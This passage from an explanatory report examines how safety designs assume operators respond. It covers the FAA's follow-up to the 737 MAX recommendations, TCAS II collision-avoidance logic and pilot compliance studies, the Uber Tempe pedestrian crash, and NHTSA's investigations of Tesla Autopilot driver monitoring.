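3. Tell foreign regulators about the second recommendation.
4. Develop robust methods for checking assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures.
5. Write those methods into its rules and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions it already permits.
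6. Develop design standards for tools that show pilots which failure to deal with first.
7. Require such tools in airliners.

As of October 2026, it is unclear how many of the seven recommendations the NTSB regards as complete. In slides from February 2021, the FAA (2021) promised to implement all the MAX recommendations together with a new US law. The first recommendation is the furthest along because of the 2020 redesign, and the evidence on the others is mixed.

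### The law of 2020 and what followed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Part of the Act, codified in the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements*, requires an applicant for certification of a new airliner to show that its design allows for realistic pilot response times. Those times must be based on test data, analysis or other technical validation, and reflect the scientific consensus among human factors experts. The requirement would replace the "immediate action" in the flight test guide, but it takes effect only after the FAA has issued certain regulations, and it is unclear whether the FAA has done so.

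The Act also stops manufacturers from promising customers a particular amount of pilot training before the FAA has decided how much is needed. Since December 2022, new airliner designs have needed an alerting system that separates warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew prioritise. Designs whose makers applied for certification before 27 December 2020 are exempt, including the 737-10, the longest MAX.

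In return for that exemption, Congress required further safety improvements on every MAX, including a calculated third source for angle of attack and a way to silence a false stick shaker. New aircraft must have them one year after the FAA certifies the 737-10, and no MAX may fly without them three years after that certification. The calculated source should make a false reading easier to detect, and silencing the shaker would remove one distraction that Boeing left out of its simulator tests.

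The FAA's main change to its safety assessment rules, *System Safety Assessments* (August 2024), mostly concerns hidden failures and consistency between different aircraft systems. It applies to new certification applications, so it does not make manufacturers reassess aircraft already in service, which the NTSB's second recommendation would require. The FAA lists four NTSB recommendations that the rule answers. Two date from 1999, and none is among the seven from 2019.

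The FAA goes further on pilots in the guidance that accompanies the rule. It now advises manufacturers to consider the errors crews can reasonably be expected to make after a failure, the alerts they receive and their ability to detect the fault. On instructions from Congress, it also emphasises clear documentation of pilot response times, which should make assumptions easier for reviewers to challenge. However, the guidance is voluntary, and manufacturers may propose another way to comply.

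Researchers and industry have both worked on the fourth recommendation. Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, at the US transport department's Volpe Center, reviewed research for the FAA in response to the Act. Flight crew assumptions and pilot response time are two of the twelve topics in GAMA (2023), from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association. GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* lists a method for predicting crew errors, published in December 2024, and a guide to choosing representative pilots for certification tests, published a year later. Manufacturers can use these publications, but they come from an industry body and are not binding.

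Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reports that the FAA must now include airline pilots with varying levels of experience when it evaluates the training for a new aircraft. Such pilots might have cast more doubt on Boeing's assumptions, but only if the evaluators had also switched on the stick shaker.

A committee advising the FAA had suggested extending the check beyond certification by having manufacturers share the assumptions and conclusions of their safety assessments with airlines, then use the airlines' feedback to test them. The FAA (2022) responded that it would evaluate existing rules, policy and industry standards on the human-machine interface. The suggestion is good because airlines see how ordinary crews respond in everyday operations. But most airlines would have had little to report about MCAS, because pilots had to respond to it only after a rare sensor failure.

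The NTSB's recommendations on diagnostic tools have progressed more slowly. In October 2024, five years after the NTSB made them, a human factors subcommittee advising the FAA (2024) was still calling for research on standards for new alerting systems to begin as soon as possible. It expected the work to take several years.

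## Collision avoidance and pilots who do not follow the advisory

Airliners carry TCAS II (Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System), which tracks nearby aircraft and issues a resolution advisory if a collision looks likely. It is a last resort for when air traffic control and the pilots' own lookout have failed. The calculation behind each advisory assumes the pilots will obey it promptly. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on board, after one crew followed its advisory and the other did the opposite.

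### How TCAS II chooses an advisory

TCAS II sends radio interrogations to the transponders of other aircraft, and uses their replies to work out each one's distance, closing speed and altitude. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air traffic management organisation, credits the American scientist John Morrel with the idea of measuring the danger by time instead of distance:

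τ = distance ÷ closing speed

Two jets flying head-on at 480 knots each are still about 6.7 nautical miles (12 km) apart when τ is 25 seconds. A light aircraft with the same τ would be much closer. The threshold for an advisory is typically 25 to 30 seconds, according to Chludzinski (2009), in *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1*, and shorter at low altitude. When τ falls below it and the altitudes also conflict, the computer goes through roughly these steps:

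1. It projects its own aircraft's path twice, once climbing and once descending, as if the pilot responded in a standard way.
2. It picks the direction that gives more vertical distance at the closest point, and avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can.
3. It picks the mildest instruction that gives enough distance.
4. If the other aircraft also has TCAS II, the two computers exchange their choices over a data link so that one aircraft goes up and the other down. If both choose the same direction at once, the aircraft with the higher transponder address, a fixed identification number, changes its choice.
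5. It repeats the assessment every second, and can strengthen, weaken or *reverse* the advisory, for example from "climb" to "descend".

Most encounters don't need the fourth step. EUROCONTROL found that both aircraft received an advisory in only about 16% of cases.

### The standard pilot

*Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic* (Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, 2006) gives the standard pilot response to an advisory. The pilot does nothing for 5 seconds, then accelerates the aircraft vertically at 0.25 g (a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity) until it reaches the target vertical speed. For an ordinary "climb" or "descend" advisory, the target is 1,500 feet per minute.

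Let d be the delay, a the acceleration, v the target vertical speed and T the time from the advisory to the closest point. An aircraft that starts in level flight then changes altitude by

z = v × (T − d − v/2a)

Suppose two aircraft are flying level towards each other at the same altitude, and each receives an advisory 25 seconds before they would meet. With v at 25 feet per second and a at about 8 feet per second squared, a pilot who complies moves the aircraft about 460 feet (140 m). The last row below shows a slower response that analysts also simulate, with a 9-second delay and a vertical speed of only 500 feet per minute.

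| What the pilots do | Vertical separation at the closest point |
|---|---|
| Both comply | 920 feet |
| One complies, one ignores the advisory | 460 feet |
| One complies, one does the opposite at the same rate | 0 feet |
| Both respond slowly and weakly | 260 feet |

When one pilot ignores the advisory, the other pilot's manoeuvre still provides half of the intended separation, which may be enough. But a pilot who does the opposite of the advisory cancels out the other's manoeuvre. The pilot who complied is then flying towards a collision because of the advisory, and TCAS can only help by reversing that advisory.

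### Two crews who obeyed the controller

On 31 January 2001, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 carrying 677 people between them were converging near Yaizu, Japan. As TCAS told the 747's crew to climb and the DC-10's crew to descend, a controller told the 747's crew to descend. The 747's crew obeyed the controller and the DC-10's crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. After seeing each other's aircraft, the pilots avoided a collision with violent last-moment manoeuvres, which injured 100 people on the 747.

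The same thing happened at Überlingen on 1 July 2002, between a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757. The controller, unaware that either aircraft had received an advisory, told the Tupolev's crew to descend while TCAS was telling them to climb. The 757's crew followed their TCAS instruction to descend.

Both crews that disobeyed their advisories were following a controller's instructions, as pilots routinely do. TCAS coordinates its advisories with the other aircraft but not with the controller, so its logic was built on the assumption that pilots would follow the advisory whenever it conflicted with the controller's instructions.

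EUROCONTROL groups the two cases together, but TCAS failed to reverse the advisories for different reasons. Both Japanese aircraft had version 6.04a of the software, which, as Zeitlin and colleagues explain, could reverse an advisory only against an aircraft without TCAS. At Überlingen both aircraft had version 7.0, which could reverse advisories between two TCAS aircraft. Two of its rules got in the way:

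- The computer kept an advisory for as long as it projected that the advisory would work, and the projection assumed that its own pilot was complying. A "climb" could therefore look adequate in an aircraft that was descending.
- A reversal required more than a minimal vertical separation. Two aircraft that descended together, within 100 feet of each other's altitude, did not meet this condition.

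The designers had provided reversals partly for pilots who disobeyed, but the first rule took the pilot's obedience for granted.

### Monitoring whether the pilot complies

EUROCONTROL's specialists had predicted difficulties with the reversal logic. They started monitoring European traffic for them in 2001 and soon found cases. Two involved a single large airline over 14 months, from which Zeitlin and colleagues extrapolate a rate of 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ events per flight hour across Europe. Multiplying this by an estimated 4.6 × 10⁻³ chance that such an event ends in a collision gives 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per flight hour, or about one every four years. This rate is about 20 times the usual limit for a catastrophic failure.

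An estimate based on two events is very uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the event rate runs from about an eighth of the central figure to nearly four times it. At the central rate, Europe would have had about three more collisions between Überlingen and the end of 2015, when the corrected software became compulsory for all larger civil aircraft. EUROCONTROL's guide describes eight more occurrences in the five years after Überlingen but no further collision of this kind, so the estimate was probably too high, but even the bottom of the interval would have exceeded the limit.

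EUROCONTROL proposed changing the logic in CP112, and an expert committee evaluated an enhanced version, CP112E, which changed both rules that had prevented a reversal. The computer now compares its own aircraft's vertical speed with the advisory. If the pilot is not complying, it projects the aircraft's path from the measured vertical speed instead of the advised one. CP112E also relaxed the requirement for a minimum vertical separation.

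These changes became part of version 7.1, whose standard came out in 2008. If one crew disobeys its advisory, the other crew gets a reversed advisory, and the disobedient crew gets a new one that matches what it is already doing. A pilot who is descending despite a "climb" advisory might then hear "maintain vertical speed".

Timing limits what a reversal can do. Version 7.1 does not use this reversal logic in the first 10 seconds after the initial advisory, because the pilot needs time to comply, or in the last 4 seconds before the closest point, because a reversal would come too late. In the earlier example where one pilot does the opposite of the advisory, assume that the compliant pilot reacts to the reversal in 2.5 seconds, again at 0.25 g. A reversal at the earliest moment, with 15 seconds left, would then produce about 470 feet of separation, while one with 4 seconds left would produce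 about 10 feet.

CP112E is a good but limited patch. When one pilot disobeys, the two aircraft can now avoid each other, but only if the other pilot obeys the first advisory and then a second one that reverses it. The patch was also slow to reach the fleet. Europe required version 7.1, which includes CP112E, on new aircraft from March 2012 and on existing ones from December 2015, more than 13 years after Überlingen. In April 2025, US rules still allowed version 7.0 at all altitudes and 6.04a, the version on both Japanese aircraft, outside the band of high-altitude airspace with reduced vertical spacing.

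### What the simulations found

The committee had several teams test CP112E on computer-generated encounters. Their main measure was the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near mid-air collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it. They counted an encounter as a near mid-air collision if the aircraft came within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, and estimated that about one in ten of these would be a real collision.

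Each team generated encounters from statistical models of air traffic and replayed them with different software and different pilots. MITRE, a US research organisation, ran 1,086,000 encounters for each combination, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran about a million. The table gives results for encounters between two aircraft with TCAS.

| Simulation | Both pilots comply | One ignores, version 7.0 | One ignores, CP112E on both |
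|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE, US traffic | 2.3% | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| Lincoln Laboratory, European traffic | 2.0% | 23.1% | 20.2% |
| Lincoln Laboratory, international standard traffic | 1.0% | 42.2% | 32.0% |
| European team, international standard traffic | Not reported | 11.0% | 7.0% |

The last two rows use nominally the same traffic model, but their results for version 7.0 differ by a factor of almost four. The absolute figures therefore depend on details of the simulation and are a poor guide to risk in real airspace. The comparison across each row is more informative, and all the teams agree on the direction of the change. In the European traffic model, CP112E cuts the risk ratio from 23.1% to 20.2% when one pilot ignores the advisory. If that pilot complied, the ratio would fall to 2.0%.

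CP112E works better in the encounters it was designed for. Lincoln Laboratory simulated 250,000 encounters of the Überlingen type and found that CP112E reduced near-collisions by 46%. The reduction was only about 24% at the lowest altitudes, where advisories come 15 to 20 seconds before the closest approach and leave little time to detect that a pilot is not following them. When pilots responded slowly, the reduction was about 10%.

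Dropping the assumption that pilots comply makes the software perform slightly worse when they do. For the complete version 7.1, Chludzinski examined about 8.4 million encounters that engineers had designed to be as awkward as possible. When one pilot ignored the advisory, the new software prevented 648 near-collisions that occurred under version 7.0 but introduced 40 new ones. When both pilots complied perfectly, it prevented none and introduced 23. In most of the 23, an aircraft was climbing or descending at 5,000 feet per minute when its pilot was told to reverse direction. Such an aircraft takes several seconds to reverse even if the pilot follows the instruction exactly, and the software could misclassify this as both aircraft chasing each other. Nearly all of these cases also required an uncommon combination of equipment, so Chludzinski did not consider them a cause for alarm.

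The older logic is therefore better only if pilot compliance exceeds about 99%, according to Zeitlin and colleagues. They had already found from radar recordings of traffic around Boston that most pilots did not respond promptly and correctly, and that a fairly high proportion moved the wrong way.

### From "Adjust vertical speed" to "Level off"

Some pilots went the wrong way because they had misunderstood the advisory. Version 7.0 had a milder type of advisory for an aircraft climbing or descending too fast towards another. A voice announced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", and pilots had to read their instruments to learn that they should reduce their vertical speed to 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 feet per minute. Some increased it instead. A EUROCONTROL study found 15 opposite responses to initial advisories of this type in French airspace in 2004 and 2005.

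Version 7.1 replaced all four with a single instruction, "Level off, level off", which requires a vertical speed of zero. This is sometimes a stronger manoeuvre than the situation needs, but pilots level off on every flight and the words state the goal. The new advisory also makes disobedience easier to detect, because pilots who comply differ more from those who do not. According to Chludzinski, the change prevented 60 near-collisions in the artificially difficult encounters and caused 17 new ones.

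In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) later used the fairer of their two methods to assess 759 "Level off" advisories from real flights over Europe, and counted one opposite response. They had no matching count for the old wording, so the size of the improvement is unknown, but a change of wording could hardly achieve a better result.

### How often pilots comply

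Michalski and Drozdowski of EUROCONTROL analysed a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. They found 1,256 initial advisories, about one for every 7,000 hours, and examined those that lasted at least eight seconds. Their two methods of scoring the pilots' responses gave very different results.

| Eight seconds after the advisory | Method A | Method B |
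|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | Not a separate category | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed with what the advisory required. Method B allows for the standard five-second delay and 0.25 g acceleration, and checks whether the pilot has changed the vertical speed enough in the right direction. If a pilot is climbing at 2,000 feet per minute when told to level off, and responds exactly like the standard pilot, the aircraft is still climbing at about 550 feet per minute after eight seconds. Method A can therefore classify a perfect response as opposite to the advisory.

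The more alarming figures have nevertheless spread more widely. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international federations of airline pilots (IFALPA) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA), warns that 34% of pilots manoeuvred in the opposite direction. It may use that figure because the first edition of the study contained only Method A. Airbus tells crews that pilots do not follow advisories correctly in more than 40% of cases, a figure that agrees with Method B. In 2025 IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to add measures based on Method B to the data dashboard it shares with airlines.

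Under Method B, pilots appear slow and hesitant more than disobedient, but the results still conflict with the standard pilot model. Crews followed only 29% of "climb" advisories and 34% of "descend" advisories. Crews in level flight, as in the worked example, did worst. Of 38 such crews told to climb or descend, 2 were following the advisory after eight seconds and 24 had not measurably responded. The numbers are small and the radar updated only every four seconds, but it should have been easy to distinguish a pilot who reacts within five seconds from one who does nothing.

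The CP112E patch depends on reversed advisories, but these were so rare that the study provides almost no evidence about them. Only five lasted at least eight seconds. By Method A, two pilots followed the reversal, one responded too strongly, one responded too weakly and one went the wrong way.

TCAS also sometimes cannot issue an advisory. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary of the same study, reports that an average of 50 aircraft a day were flying in a mode that alerts pilots to nearby traffic but gives no instructions.

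The study did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. Zeitlin and colleagues' committee considered several possible reasons, including a controller's instruction, a pilot's belief that the other aircraft was in sight, high workload and a misread display. The radar data cast some doubt on believed sightings as a general explanation. Pilots are more likely to see other traffic at low altitude, where aircraft are slower, but they also failed to follow many advisories at high altitude.

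### A crew that complied, and a broken foot

In a more recent case, the crew did what the rules require. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *Accident in the airspace over Östergötland on 18 June 2025* (2026) concerns a Norwegian Boeing 737 with 125 people on board, descending towards Stockholm Skavsta airport. Two Hungarian Gripen fighters were climbing towards it at about 9,000 feet per minute. The controller had assigned the airliner and the fighters levels 2,000 feet apart, twice the required minimum, and everyone kept to their clearances. But the fighters were climbing so fast that TCAS issued the 737's crew an advisory to climb, even though the aircraft were never less than 3,400 feet apart vertically.

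The commander disconnected the autopilot and pulled up. The 737 had been descending at 1,000 feet per minute and sank only another 34 feet before it began to climb. With the standard pilot's five-second delay and 0.25 g acceleration, it would have sunk about 100 feet, so the commander reacted faster than the standard pilot, pulled harder, or both. The floor of the rear galley dropped by just over two metres and then rose quickly, and a cabin crew member standing there broke a foot. When investigators flew a similar manoeuvre in a simulator, their pilot produced comparable forces with control movements that felt small.

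During the climb, the controller told the crew to maintain their cleared level, although controllers may not give such instructions to an aircraft that is following an advisory. The first officer refused, saying they had to follow TCAS. In the same kind of conflict, the crews in Japan and at Überlingen had followed the controller. European rules now explicitly require pilots to follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and forbid them to manoeuvre the opposite way. This crew followed the rule under pressure, but one case can't show how well pilots in general have learned it.

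The assumption that failed here was that the other aircraft would climb like an airliner. Airliners slow their climb as they approach an assigned level, and the guidance is to stay below 1,500 feet per minute over the last 1,000 feet when there is traffic nearby. A fighter climbing at 9,000 feet per minute has to start slowing much earlier, and TCAS reacts before the fighter slows. Norwegian had reports of six advisories involving military traffic between 2016 and 2025, none with a real risk of collision. The investigators warn that frequent unnecessary advisories may reduce pilots' confidence in the system, much as the Therac-25's operators got used to pressing "proceed" after constant harmless stops. Pilots would then be less likely to follow an advisory when there is a real risk of collision.

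### ACAS X and the uncertain pilot

The FAA has funded ACAS X, a successor to TCAS II, since 2009. EUROCONTROL explains that ACAS X replaces TCAS's hand-written rules with a large table of numbers, which engineers compute in advance from a probabilistic model of how encounters develop.

The underlying mathematics is a *Markov decision process*, a standard way to describe a series of decisions whose results are partly random. It has four parts:

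- A *state* s contains everything the model needs to know about the present. Here that would include the aircraft's relative altitude, their vertical speeds, the time to the closest point, and any advisory already in force.
- An *action* a is a choice open to the system, such as "climb", "descend", "level off" or no advisory.
- The *transition probability* P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′ one second later. It depends only on the present state and action, which is what "Markov" means.
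- The *cost* C(s, a) is a penalty. A near-collision has a very large cost, while an advisory has a small one and a reversal a somewhat larger one.

The aim is to choose actions that keep the expected total cost as low as possible. Call the lowest achievable cost from state s onwards V(s). Then

V(s) = minimum over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over all possible next states. The equation says that the best action now is the one with the lowest sum of immediate cost and average future cost. *Dynamic programming* solves it backwards. At the closest point, V is simply the cost of a near-collision or zero. From those values the computer works out V for every state one second earlier, then two seconds earlier, and so on, and stores the cost of each action in the table. In flight, ACAS X estimates the probabilities of the possible current states about once a second,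 because its sensors are imperfect, and looks up the action with the lowest expected cost.

The transition probabilities account for pilot behaviour. TCAS II's standard pilot always reacts after five seconds, whereas the research behind ACAS X treated the delay as random. For example, suppose a pilot who has not yet responded has a one-in-six chance of starting to respond each second. The average delay is still five seconds, but 40% of pilots have not started after five seconds, and 16% have not after ten.

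This changes when the system should issue an advisory. If the other aircraft flies straight on at the same altitude, an advisory 15 seconds before the closest point gives 210 feet of separation with the standard pilot, which looks adequate. With the random pilot, there is a 16% chance of a response so late that the aircraft moves less than 100 feet. Issuing the advisory at 25 seconds cuts that chance to about 3%, but also produces more advisories in encounters that would have ended safely. Dynamic programming makes this trade-off for every state in the table, and makes similar ones for how strong an advisory should be and when to reverse it.

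The new model allows for slow pilots before anything has gone wrong, whereas CP112E reacts only when a pilot is visibly not complying. ACAS X also keeps the CP112E protection. International standards require every new system to monitor whether its own aircraft is complying and, if not, to use the aircraft's measured vertical speed.

But the table is only as good as the probabilities and penalties used to compute it. In the illustration, every pilot has the same chance of responding in each second, whatever the circumstances. The crew at Überlingen had a controller telling them to descend, so waiting longer would not have made them more likely to climb. A designer could add pilots who do the opposite to the model, but would then have to estimate how common they are, and Michalski and Drozdowski's two methods give 34% and 1% from the same flights. EUROCONTROL also says that the development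 of ACAS X relies mainly on simulated encounters. If the simulations leave out a kind of behaviour, the optimisation will not account for it and the tests may not reveal the gap. Of the kinds of fix described earlier, ACAS X is a new and much better model of behaviour, but safety still depends on what pilots do.

It has also been slow to arrive. The standard for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, dates from 2018. The International Civil Aviation Organization accepted it as an alternative to TCAS II in November 2022, and European rules have allowed it since March 2025. In April 2025, EUROCONTROL could not say when the first aircraft with ACAS Xa would fly in Europe, because some components still needed approval and it was unclear when manufacturers would have equipment available. As of October 2026, it is unclear whether any airline is using it there. At least 25,000 aircraft worldwide have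 TCAS II, so the standard pilot assumption will remain part of collision avoidance for many years.

Airbus took a more direct approach and connected TCAS to the autopilot and to the display that guides pilots when they fly by hand. With the autopilot engaged, the aircraft can fly the advisory itself, so safety no longer depends on how quickly or how hard the pilot pulls. A second Airbus function reduces the number of advisories in busy airspace. The autopilot connection is the closest this field has to a structural fix, but pilots can still disconnect the autopilot to obey a controller, as the crews in Japan and at Überlingen might well have done.

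## Driver assistance and the driver who is expected to watch

On the night of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing was driving itself when it struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a main road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows that the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software did not predict that she would cross in front of the car. Uber's system assumed that pedestrians cross at crosswalks and that the operator is watching, but the woman was crossing away from a crosswalk and the operator was not watching the road.

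### Crossing away from a crosswalk

Uber's software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and the usual goal of its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It treated an "other" object as stationary. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict a crossing from the person's speed if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

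The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to where she was crossing, since the design did not account for jaywalkers. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then alternated between the two before settling briefly on a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions and usually predicted that she would stay where she was or move along the next lane. Those positions alone would probably have shown that she was walking across the road.

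The part of Uber that developed the software left out jaywalking, even though another part of the company trained operators to look out for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and the company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

### One second without braking

The software classed a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s², or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. If the danger remained, the car braked to avoid the collision if it could do so within those limits. If it could not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

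At Tempe the software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed its response for one second, and the alert sounded with 0.2 seconds left. The operator was the main protection in an emergency, but the system gave her no signal when the emergency began.

Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The concern was reasonable, since 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the Uber car.

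Removing the delay alone would have achieved little so late in the sequence. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact and travelling at 43 mph. If it had started braking at once but stayed within the 5 m/s³ limit, it would have hit the woman at roughly 35 mph instead of 39. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at about 23 mph.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off in autonomous mode because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car's own braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed to under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

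### The operator's eyes

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. In a test under the same street lighting, a police officer driving the car could see a colleague in similar clothes from 637 feet away. The car's sensors first detected the woman from about 350 feet away. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked as hard as the road allowed would have needed about 170 feet to stop. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight and risk assessment as contributing factors.

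The job was a clear example of the monitoring that Bainbridge thought people could not keep up for long. The operator had completed the same 11-mile loop 73 times in autonomous mode. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both tasks to one person, which allowed it to run more cars.

Uber's rules banned phones and required operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel. A camera inside the car could have shown whether they complied, but managers seldom watched the video unless someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

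Uber stopped testing after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Its software now had a better model of behaviour, which could predict that a pedestrian might cross anywhere. It also kept an object's past positions when it reclassified the object, which made its predictions depend less on any model. Uber removed the braking delay and, with Volvo's help, left the factory emergency braking on. Leaving it on was a structural fix for the second assumption, that the operator would be watching, because the emergency brakes work whether or not the operator is looking.

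Uber still wanted the operator to watch the road. It restored the second person in the car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. The company found no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but the software has much more time to interpret what it detects at 25 mph than at 45 mph.

### How a car judges attention

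Cars on sale to the public divide the work in a similar way. In *partial automation*, which engineers call Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises and remains responsible. Tesla's Autopilot, the best-known example, combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. But its drivers are customers who have not taken a three-week training course and have no supervisor.

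A car cannot measure attention directly, so it measures something that usually accompanies it. The older method measures *steering torque*, the slight twisting force a hand applies to the wheel. If the sensor detects no torque for a while, the car shows a reminder, then adds louder warnings, and may finally switch the assistance off.

Torque on the steering wheel is weak evidence that the driver is watching the road. A driver can pull on the wheel with one hand while reading a phone, and one who is watching closely may get a warning for holding the wheel too lightly. According to InsideEVs, owners of older Teslas could supply the force by wedging an orange into the wheel.

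A cabin camera comes closer than steering torque to measuring whether the driver is paying attention, because it can estimate where the driver's head or eyes are pointing. But it can't tell whether the driver has taken in what is ahead. It also needs a clear view of the face, and the car has to fall back on torque when the view is blocked.

### What the Autopilot crashes had in common

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, began investigating Autopilot after Teslas had hit stationary emergency vehicles. It went on to review 956 crashes, from January 2018 to August 2023, in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sets aside 489 of them, for example because another driver was at fault or the data were insufficient. The other 467 fell into three groups:

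- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path.
- In 145, the car lost its grip, for example on a wet road, and left its lane.
- In 111, the driver had turned Autosteer off by moving the wheel, apparently without realising it, and the car left its lane.

The first group, the most relevant to attention, included 13 fatal crashes, in which 14 people died. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 59 of the 109 cases with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before the impact. In 19 of those 59, the hazard was visible for more than ten seconds. In a separate count of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

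These drivers were meeting Tesla's criteria for engagement when they crashed. They had given the required evidence of attention but had not reacted to a hazard in plain view.

The third group of crashes shows another weakness of using the steering wheel to check that the driver is present. The check requires a light force on the wheel, but a stronger force cancels Autosteer. Cruise control stayed on after Autosteer stopped, so the car kept its speed and a driver could easily miss the change. In 43 of the 55 cases that NHTSA examined in detail, the crash came less than five seconds after Autosteer stopped.

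Crash files cannot show how often attentive drivers prevented a collision or how Autopilot compares with ordinary driving. Tesla publishes its own crash rates, but NHTSA found that the company mostly receives automatic data from crashes in which an airbag or similar device deploys. Airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to US police.

### The recall of December 2023

After discussions with NHTSA, Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 covering 2,031,220 cars, every US model it had built with Autopilot. Tesla acknowledged that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". But according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024), it also made clear in the filing that it disagreed with NHTSA's findings.

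The remedy was a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five parts:

1. Drivers could choose to switch Autopilot on with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With this setting, turning the wheel too hard cancels the cruise control as well as Autosteer, so the car slows noticeably.
2. The car demanded more attention near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways.
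3. It monitored the driver more closely just after Autopilot came on.
4. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week.
5. On two models, the warning text became larger and moved higher on the screen.

The update spread quickly because Tesla could send it over the air. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 cars, almost 99% of those recalled, had received it by the end of 2025. Boeing and Airbus can rarely update a fleet that thoroughly. But the figure only counts cars that received the update, and within five months NHTSA had doubts about the remedy itself.

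NHTSA opened an inquiry on 25 April 2024, the day it closed the original investigation. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars, none with reported injuries. The crashes fell into the same three groups as before, in almost the same proportions.

| Crash type | Before the recall | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hits something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
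| Loss of grip | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver turns Autosteer off by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

The percentages match strikingly well, but 20 crashes are too few for them to mean much. The totals could even be read in Tesla's favour. NHTSA counted 216 crashes of these types in the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month, compared with 20 between the recall and the start of the inquiry, or four to five a month. However, the second count was preliminary, cars received the update on different days, and neither count is adjusted for the distance driven with Autopilot on.

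NHTSA tested the software with the cabin camera covered and could find no difference in when the old and new versions started warning the driver. The single-pull setting was the only part of the remedy aimed at drivers who turned Autosteer off by accident, but owners of existing cars had to find it in a menu and could turn the setting off again, even while driving. Tesla had also issued separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes, and NHTSA wanted to know why these were not part of the recall.

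As of November 2026, it is unclear whether NHTSA has reached a decision on the remedy.

### Supervised Full Self-Driving

Tesla also sells a more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It is still partial automation, so the driver must watch the road at all times. NHTSA excluded FSD from its questions about the recall, but a separate investigation concerns whether the system detects a loss of visibility and warns the driver in time.

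Glare, fog and dust can blind the cameras that FSD relies on. In March 2026 NHTSA escalated an investigation of about 3.2 million cars, a step that can lead to a recall. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports that the regulator was examining nine crashes in which the software had not alerted drivers quickly enough in poor visibility. Tesla told NHTSA that three of the nine would not have happened with newer software. In its notice, NHTSA (2026) said it would assess how well the updated software detects reduced visibility and warns the driver, and would look at six more incidents that might be related. Another investigation concerns cars that ran red lights while using FSD.

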